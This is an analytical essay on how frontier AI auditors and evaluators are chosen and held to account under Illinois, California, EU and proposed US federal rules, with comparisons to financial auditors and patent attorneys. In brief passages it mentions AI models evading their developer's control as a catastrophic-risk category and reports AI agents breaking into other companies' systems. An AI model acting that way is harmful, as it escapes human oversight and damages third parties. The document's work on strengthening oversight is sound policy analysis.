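Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar transparency laws, but Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

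The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement therefore does not cover a start-up with an enormous model but little revenue, or a rich company that has built a dangerous model using less computing power.

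From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

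The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and the security of unreleased models. It leaves most of the content to the developer, so two companies could both comply even if one set its threshold for biological weapons far higher than the other's.

### What the auditor examines

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a named executive will approve the results before release. The auditor asks for the test records and approvals for several models from the year under audit, and finds that one went on sale two days before the executive approved the results. If the deviation is material, her report must describe it, give the developer's explanation and include any recommendations for preventing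 another.

She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make the company follow its framework. She might ask the executive whether refusing to sign would have stopped the release. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have to decide how much to examine.

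Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the Act, while DLA Piper limits it to the section on frameworks. The Act's text supports the narrower reading because it requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section also covers the reports that developers publish with new models and the summaries they send the state about risks from using models internally. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

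Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Auditing compliance with this ban could require much more than checking signatures. If the Act had applied to Anthropic's February report, an auditor would have had to decide whether the miscount in the staff survey was materially misleading and, if so, whether it was a reasonable mistake. She would have needed to understand the survey well enough to judge how much one answer out of 16 mattered.

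The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. It may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Her access to internal records could resemble AAL-2 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, but the Act does not require her to test any models.

The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

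The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives the state a right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit. Everyone else may see only the conclusion and not most of the best evidence, as happened with METR's autumn assessment.

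Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit or publish the report, and breaking the developer's own framework. Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it risked in fines. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

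### "Demonstrated competence"

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". That competence includes experience "employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety.

The Illinois Act does not require a degree, supervised practice or an examination, and it does not set up a board to admit or discipline auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They do not consider this a flaw, because they expect the profession to develop in response to the requirement. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

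The standard applies to the auditing firm, which can meet part of it by hiring experts. Read literally, it doesn't require the lead auditor, who certifies the results, to have any technical knowledge. It also doesn't require the firm to assign its experts to a given audit, though a firm that left them out would struggle to show that it was competent to do the work.

No official checks the audit firm beforehand. The developer chooses its own auditor and must judge her competence, although it may benefit from choosing a weak one. If the Attorney General thought the auditor was incompetent, he could presumably argue in court that the developer had not obtained the audit the Act requires. A judge would then have to decide what competence in frontier safety means, after the audit report had appeared.

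Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on her findings. The Act has no rule against an auditor auditing a former employer or negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

Malackowski and Malackowski doubt that any existing group fits the role. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but would need to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but they mostly test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski treat such relationships as forbidden, but the Act's text forbids only a financial interest, and co-writing a paper is not obviously one.

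Free computing is a harder case. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's own models had taken part. The credits may just be something the client supplies for the job, like a desk in its office. But an evaluator that depended on free credits for the rest of its research would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company providing them. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such an arrangement would disqualify an auditor.

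### Compliance without adequacy

The auditor in the example found a late signature, but she was not required to ask whether the biological weapons test would have caught a dangerous model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. METR's objection in the spring, that Anthropic had set itself the wrong test, would fall outside the audit's scope.

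The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. The auditor can check that this review took place without agreeing with the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) goes further than the Act, describing AI audits as exercises in which developers have to demonstrate that their safeguards work.

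An audit of this kind also depends on how clearly the developer writes its framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complains that several companies make commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer cannot break. Because Illinois can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer has a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever the Act allows it. The ten required topics limit this by making developers describe some thresholds and safeguards, but they set no minimum for either.

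The center wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Until one does, the Illinois audit mostly resembles a patent attorney's work, because the auditor compares facts with a written text. An examiner could already write questions on Section 10, such as how soon a developer must publish a materially changed framework (within 30 days), but the answers would not show whether a candidate can tell a good biological weapons test from a bad one.

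### Whether Illinois acted too early

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, but several technology trade groups opposed it, mainly because of the audit requirement. NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, so developers would risk a fine for failing to find "non-existent auditors" for an undefined kind of audit. After the bill passed, NetChoice asked the governor in its *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit clause.

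The Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar case in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It wanted Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep their work consistent, and whether the state needs to license them. Virginia has ordered a study of these questions, including whether a licensing scheme is feasible.

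The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the industry's argument weak. Audits do not start until 2028, so auditors and developers have time to prepare, and the requirement should encourage people to develop the missing methods. The audit also checks a company only against its own framework, which does not require experts to agree on how safe a model should be.

The last point answers much of the objection. Accountants already have published standards for planning audits, collecting evidence and reporting the results, and they apply some of these to subjects other than money. They have no agreed measure of when a frontier model is safe enough, but the Illinois audit mostly doesn't need one. NetChoice also testified against a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but the enacted law contains no such ban.

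The trade groups were right that nobody certifies these auditors, and CCIA's prediction of inconsistent evaluations is plausible. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". Two honest firms could disagree about whether one late signature matters, and no professional body would settle the disagreement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

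It is now harder to argue that developers cannot find auditors to hire, because the companies that promised the White House in December to hire external auditors must expect to find some. Those auditors may not be good, however.

Developers may also be guarded with the auditors they hire. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028 so that companies can fix problems early. Trial audits would also give the auditors some practice.

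Illinois may eventually stop needing its own audit arrangements, because the state can instead accept compliance with a federal law that requires equivalent or stricter audits. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill that would license the auditors.

### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register. SB 813 lets the state designate some organisations as especially qualified.

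The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". This makes such audits a reserved activity, like representing inventors at the German patent office.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The definition could include an audit of an ordinary company's hiring software, but it probably excludes much of METR's work, because running a model on difficult software tasks does not assess controls that a law requires.

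An auditor who checked whether a frontier developer was following its framework would probably have to register, because California also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. An auditor who did this only under Illinois law might not have to. The registration law does not define "state law", but applicants must list the California laws under which they audit, which suggests that the term covers only California law.

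California does not require developers to have their frameworks audited, as Cooley notes. For frontier AI, the register therefore controls who may do voluntary audits.

### What an applicant files

An auditor registers by sending the agency her business name and contact details, the list of California laws, and a description of her services of up to 500 words. She also lists any relevant certifications or accreditations, though she may have none. She must submit a standard operating procedure that names any standards she applies and gives the basis for any claims that her methods are accurate or reliable. She may redact trade secrets from the procedure.

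Someone who had never studied AI could complete all this truthfully. The law does not require the agency to test applicants and does not explicitly allow it to reject incompetent ones. The agency can adopt regulations and further professional standards on competence, so it could make entry requirements stricter later without a new law.

Each auditor receives a registration number and must display it in advertisements. The website must prominently state that registration is not a state endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement might take the number as a sign of quality. Even people who follow the subject closely can overestimate these laws. The Transparency Coalition, which supported them, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the two laws together establish a "state licensing process".

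The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register for a related reason. Its witness warned at a hearing that a register without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to the website Citizen Portal. A supporter replied that registered auditors could create public confidence, as audited accounts do. That comparison assumes registered auditors would do reliable work, which the Chamber disputed. Accountants earn public confidence partly by qualifying before they sign audits.

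California is reserving AI safety audit work without first testing the auditors, though it may or may not add a test later. Germany tested its patent attorneys for 33 years before it reserved patent work for them.

### Independence and competence in California

California's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if she has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. She may not evaluate a system that she helped to design or operate. Her firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

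Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. An auditor can therefore ask the company for a job as soon as the audit is finished, unless the agency adds a rule against it or the hope of a job had already impaired her judgment. This could matter a great deal in frontier AI, where developers often hire auditors away.

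AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills "collectively", including any specialised expertise the subject requires. This fits the mixed teams that Brundage and Chiodo recommend. It also means the law does not have to define what any one member must know. The firm decides whether its team meets this standard, and the agency may review that decision only after a complaint.

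Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This avoids the problem NetChoice described in Illinois, of having to comply with a standard that does not exist. But where no appropriate standard exists, auditors can use whatever methods they consider competent. The EPO can fail a candidate for misapplying the European Patent Convention, but California's agency would find it much harder to show that an auditor had used the wrong method to examine a new kind of model.

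Under AB 1405, the audit report must describe the scope, the results and suitable remedies for any deficiency. It must also identify anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence or access. These disclosures could help with the abstraction errors that worry Brundage and colleagues, as long as the auditor knows that something is missing. But she has to give the report only to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, whereas Illinois requires the publication of at least a redacted copy.

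The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, refer the case to the Attorney General, and remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Auditing firms may not punish employees who report them. They must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

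### Licensed accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but they can meet the rules on reports, independence and team competence by following their profession's own standards. These include the AICPA's code of conduct and its standards for attestation, in which an accountant reports on someone else's claims. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

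This makes accountants the only AI auditors in California with a licence they can lose. But they earned it by studying accounting, either for four years or under the 150-hour rule, and passing an exam that was not about AI. The AICPA's code requires competence and due care, so an accountant who knows nothing about machine learning should refuse the work or bring in someone who does, but in practice the firm would again be judging its own competence.

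The arrangement could favour large accounting firms over small AI evaluators. The firms already have written procedures for independence and record-keeping, while an evaluator with better engineers would have to create them. Accountants are well suited to checking for a late signature but not to checking the biological weapons test, so whether this improves audits depends on the task.

### How California will designate IVOs

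SB 813 comes closer to testing competence in advance, but only for organisations that volunteer. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying suitable metrics and methods.

A nonprofit seeking the designation would send the agency its qualifications, proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let officials check its claims. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

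A designated IVO reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under these procedures, it must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the state must certify IVOs by January 2028. The legislative text sets that deadline only for the criteria and procedures, and gives no date for the first designation.

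The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Employees of companies that an IVO might assess will therefore advise on who can become an IVO. These engineers know the technology, but their employers have an interest in lenient auditors. The agency makes the final decision.

No developer has to use an IVO, and other registered auditors may do the same work. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main legal incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case.

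Under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private organisation had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission on AI safety. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the plan for the state to develop safety standards, according to BSA's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The agency can still identify standards that others have written, but it no longer has a mandate to write standards that auditors might one day be examined on.

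BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the amended bill. It objected that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court.

The complaint about qualifications describes the statute accurately, but the agency could put all four requirements into its criteria. Most of the EPO's conditions for candidates are likewise in regulations, and the treaty gives only an outline. Instead of audits, BSA would prefer companies to rely on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which they can carry out themselves. There would then be no need to choose competent auditors.

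The German route admits individual people, while the American laws deal mainly with firms and organisations.

| | German patent attorney | Illinois auditor | California registered auditor | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is admitted** | A person whom the Chamber of Patent Attorneys admits | No admission; the developer chooses a person or firm | Any person or firm that registers | An organisation that the state agency designates |
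| **On what proof** | Science or engineering degree, practical year, 34 months of training and a state examination; or ten years of practice instead of the training | "Demonstrated competence", with no official check beforehand | Business details, any certifications and a written procedure; no test of competence | Qualifications and methods, judged by criteria due by January 2028 |
| **For which reserved activity** | Representing others before the patent office for a living, shared with lawyers | None; the developer must hire a competent and independent auditor | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law, from January 2029 | None; use is voluntary |
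| **Under whose discipline** | The Chamber and the courts | No disciplinary body; the Act's fines fall on the developer | The state agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants | The state agency, which can suspend or end the designation |

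## The European Union: outside evaluators of AI models and licensed financial auditors

Illinois lets a frontier developer decide who is competent to audit it. The European Union does not allow this for company accounts, whose auditors need a personal licence that requires education, practical training and an examination. But an outside evaluator of AI models needs no licence in the EU and only has to satisfy whoever appoints them, either the developer or the European Commission, the EU's executive.

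### How a financial auditor qualifies

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006), known as the Audit Directive, sets minimum rules that member states write into their own laws. It reserves statutory audits, the audits of accounts that the law requires, for people and firms that a member state has approved.

In the EU, a school leaver who wants to become a statutory auditor must qualify for university entrance and then complete a course of theoretical instruction, which need not be a degree. Candidates also need at least three years of practical training, about as long as the EPO and Germany require of patent attorneys, and must spend at least two-thirds of it with an approved auditor or firm. Finally, they take an examination at the level of a university final exam.

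The examination covers ten core subjects, including accounting theory, international accounting standards, financial analysis, internal control, auditing standards and professional ethics. It also covers nine others as far as they are relevant to auditing, such as tax law, insolvency law, statistics and computer systems. Unlike Germany's patent examination, it tests technical knowledge as well as law, although a member state may exempt candidates from subjects they passed at university.

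A member state may also approve people without this preparation if they have either 15 years' experience in finance, law and accountancy, or seven years' experience in those fields plus the practical training. They must still pass the examination.

An auditor approved in Lisbon never has to retake the licensing exam, but she must keep up her knowledge through continuing education. If she moves to Munich, Germany can either test her on the German law she needs or require an adaptation period of up to three years.

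### Who controls the firms

Companies often hire a firm rather than an individual. A state may approve an audit firm only if everyone who carries out statutory audits for it is an approved auditor. Qualified auditors or approved firms must also hold most of the voting rights and most of the seats on its management body. For each audit, the firm names at least one approved auditor who takes an active part in the work, and an approved auditor signs the report. The firm can bring in outside experts, but they can't replace the approved auditor.

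Each member state has an authority that oversees auditors. The people who govern it must have had no ties to an audit firm for three years, and practising auditors may help with specific tasks but not with decisions. The profession therefore has less control than German patent attorneys have over their examination.

At least every six years, inspectors review the work of auditors who carry out audits that EU law requires, and they read a selection of the audit files. If the work is poor, the authority can fine the auditor, publish her name, ban her from signing reports for up to three years or withdraw her licence.

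The Directive also limits the client's power over its auditor. Shareholders, not the managers whose figures she checks, normally appoint her, and the company may not dismiss her for disagreeing about an accounting treatment. After the audit, she must wait at least a year before taking a key management job with the client, or two years if the client is a listed company, a bank or an insurer.

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a "true and fair view" and reports any serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business. The Directive excludes any assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. AI evaluators, by contrast, often have to judge what could happen in the future, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

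### Adding sustainability to the licence

In 2022, the EU extended the auditors' licence to a newer field, checking companies' sustainability reports, which cover matters such as emissions and working conditions. New auditors who want to do this work must take an exam in four more subjects and spend at least eight months of their training on it. Auditors approved before 2024 are exempt from the extra exam but must learn the subject through continuing education.

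One of the four subjects is the standards for checking these reports. The Commission has until July 2027 to adopt EU standards, and member states may use national ones in the meantime. The EU therefore put the subject on the syllabus more than four years before its current deadline for adopting them. Inspectors were also new to this work, and until the end of 2025 member states could let them review it without any experience of it.

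This suggests that a licence can come before settled standards. But the EU was extending the licences of financial auditors, who already knew how to plan an audit, collect evidence and stay independent of a client. It has no licensed AI evaluators to start from.

### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies can fulfil these duties by following a code of practice published in 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains that they may also comply in other ways.

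The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's rules on external evaluation. A developer that follows the code must assess at least four risks before releasing a model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Its own staff test the model for these risks, and independent external evaluators normally must test it too.

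When a developer is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the code requires outside evaluators with significant expertise in the subject and experience of testing models. They must have secure ways of handling information and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. They may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. An evaluator that relied on the developer's free computing credits might fail this last requirement, but the code does not define how much support is too much.

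The code also suggests suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. If the field is too new for that, studying it or working in a neighbouring one can count instead. The qualifications seem intended mainly for the developer's own teams, and none is compulsory.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a model more capable than any existing one should not. The developer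 makes this comparison itself and must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The second exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, and the code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The developer may release the model if it still judges the risk acceptable after allowing for the added uncertainty. This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to make the job attractive.

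A developer that appoints an evaluator must explain its choice to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office allows it. The Office may therefore learn that an evaluator was unsuitable only when people are already using the model.

After release, the developer must normally give other outside evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards. It usually may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This limit gives evaluators more freedom to publish than METR had in its spring review, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators too.

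Almost a year after the code appeared, the AI Office was still working out what qualifications evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the question, planned for July. The AI Office does not seem to have published any requirements since.

### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, so it does not have to rely on evaluators chosen by developers. It can do this to check compliance when it has too little information, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

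These experts must meet the same conditions as members of the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* lists the conditions as expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Candidates do not have to hold a particular degree, complete a period of training or pass an examination, so the Commission has to judge them largely on their past work.

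According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics. One is Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. When choosing members, the Commission also considered nationality and gender, and it allowed at most three from any one country. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

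The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission chooses experts for an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members directly or select others through an open call, and it may keep a standing list of experts. Unlike the EPO's list, this one would not license the people on it.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers her ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. It can then require the company to give her access that includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what she tested.

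Uuk (2026), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, asked for stricter rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Unlike the draft, the final version requires experts to declare their interests. Uuk also wanted to bar experts from working for AI providers for 12 months after an appointment, and he suggested technical criteria such as a record of independent assessments. The final rules on experts include neither, though the Commission could put the criteria in a call for experts.

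### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and its first major test involves AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

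In early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission can order an evaluation before it opens a formal case. There is no public sign that it has appointed an expert under Article 92, so it is too early to tell how well it chooses them.

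### A lasting licence or a new judgment each time

A financial auditor works for all her clients under one licence. If she approves false accounts for a bakery chain, the licensing authority can stop her from auditing a bank, so she has a strong reason to refuse even if the chain threatens to take its business elsewhere. Because she is licensed, the bank's shareholders also do not have to assess her training themselves.

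An AI evaluator has no licence that can be revoked, so if she does careless work for one developer, another can still hire her and may even prefer her for it. The Commission can end the appointment of an expert it chose if she loses her independence or fails to protect secrets. It can also do so if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that she does not meet the criteria, but a developer is unlikely to complain that its evaluator is too lenient. The Commission could decline to appoint her again, but developers could still hire her.

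An expert on biological viruses may know nothing about cyberattacks, and a general licence covering both risks would not reveal this. The EU's approach to AI evaluators guards against this problem because the code requires the developer to find someone with expertise in the particular risk, and the Commission can choose its experts in the same way.

Financial auditors face this kind of check too. Before accepting each audit, they must document whether they are independent of the client and have the competent staff, time and resources to do the work. They must also hold a licence, which sets a minimum standard. AI evaluators have no equivalent licence, so AI evaluation relies entirely on checking their suitability for each job.

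How well it works depends on who judges the evaluators. A developer may know which evaluator is best and still have reasons to choose a more lenient one. The Commission has less reason to do that, but it needs enough technical staff to recognise a good evaluator. In a statement published with the code's safety chapter in 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the office would lose talent to places like Britain's AI Security Institute if it relied on its usual hiring methods.

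### The case for waiting

One reason not to license evaluators yet is that their methods may change faster than an examination could. The code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations and defines the term as going beyond best practice. Examiners can most easily test accepted practice, so a candidate could answer every question correctly without knowing the methods the code requires. CREST faces a similar problem with new technology, but it can at least check whether a candidate has found a hidden file.

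Uuk describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very limited and would let experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028. After that, he would exclude anyone who had had a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous year. He compares this rule with that of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

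Uuk's proposal concerns past employment, but the same reasoning applies to a licence. If the EU now required AI evaluators to complete the Audit Directive's three years of training, the first trainees would not qualify until about the end of 2029. Unless existing evaluators could continue without the training, developers might struggle to find anyone with a licence. The code's second exception could then let them release models with no outside evaluation, so the licence could reduce the number of outside evaluations in the EU.

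The drawback of waiting is that nobody routinely checks whether evaluators do good work. But the EU could adopt other parts of the Audit Directive without requiring an examination. The AI Office could review a sample of outside evaluations each year, much as inspectors review audit files, and publish its findings. Its reviewers would sometimes disagree about the best method, but they should still be able to spot a biological weapons test that was too short or too easy to reveal much.

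## Proposals to accredit or license auditors of frontier AI

The EU's AI Office could review outside evaluations without first approving the evaluators. Several American and British proposals would instead have auditors approved before they begin work. The two most detailed, neither of which is in force, are a proposal by Brundage and his co-authors to accredit both people and firms, and one by members of the US Congress to license independent verification organisations.

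### An accreditation programme with specialties

Brundage and colleagues want the organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme for auditors. Candidates would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. A developer could tell from the endorsements that an auditor was qualified to examine its testing for biological weapons risks, but perhaps not the security of its servers.

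Firms could earn accreditation by employing accredited staff and having procedures for checking their own work. Governments might then require an accredited firm in some situations, such as when they buy AI systems. Each audit would have a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes overall responsibility, much like the team leader in Britain's CHECK scheme.

The recommendation lists what auditors should know but does not specify a degree, a period of supervised practice or an examination. The closest it comes to supervised practice is allowing people without accreditation to join audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Newcomers could learn that way while someone more senior was responsible for the result, but they would not have to do so before applying for accreditation.

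Brundage and colleagues also want to recruit professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who often have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They would give these recruits supplementary training. Germany's 34 months of training would be hard to justify to a computer scientist who planned to audit for a few weeks each summer.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB to supervise the auditors of public companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. Government would have the final say on its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

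An overseer could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having her repeat it. This seems especially useful for judgments of adequacy, where an examiner has no official answer to mark against but can at least see whether two competent people agree. However, they might agree because both used the same flawed test. Repeating audits is also expensive, so the overseer could probably afford only a few.

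### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have approved the IVOs.

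Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. The bill keeps the licence for IVOs but would require fewer companies to use an IVO.

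The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a licensed IVO only for "very large" frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "large" developer are only $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. A large developer must have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", which the bill describes in almost the same words as the Illinois Act. Very large developers would need both this audit and the IVO.

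Licensing moved to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the timetable seems to have stayed the same. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the June draft called for audits twice a year, and the July bill requires an IVO to report at least every six months.

### What an IVO would have to prove

A nonprofit that tests AI models and applies for a licence under the July bill would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also name its subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

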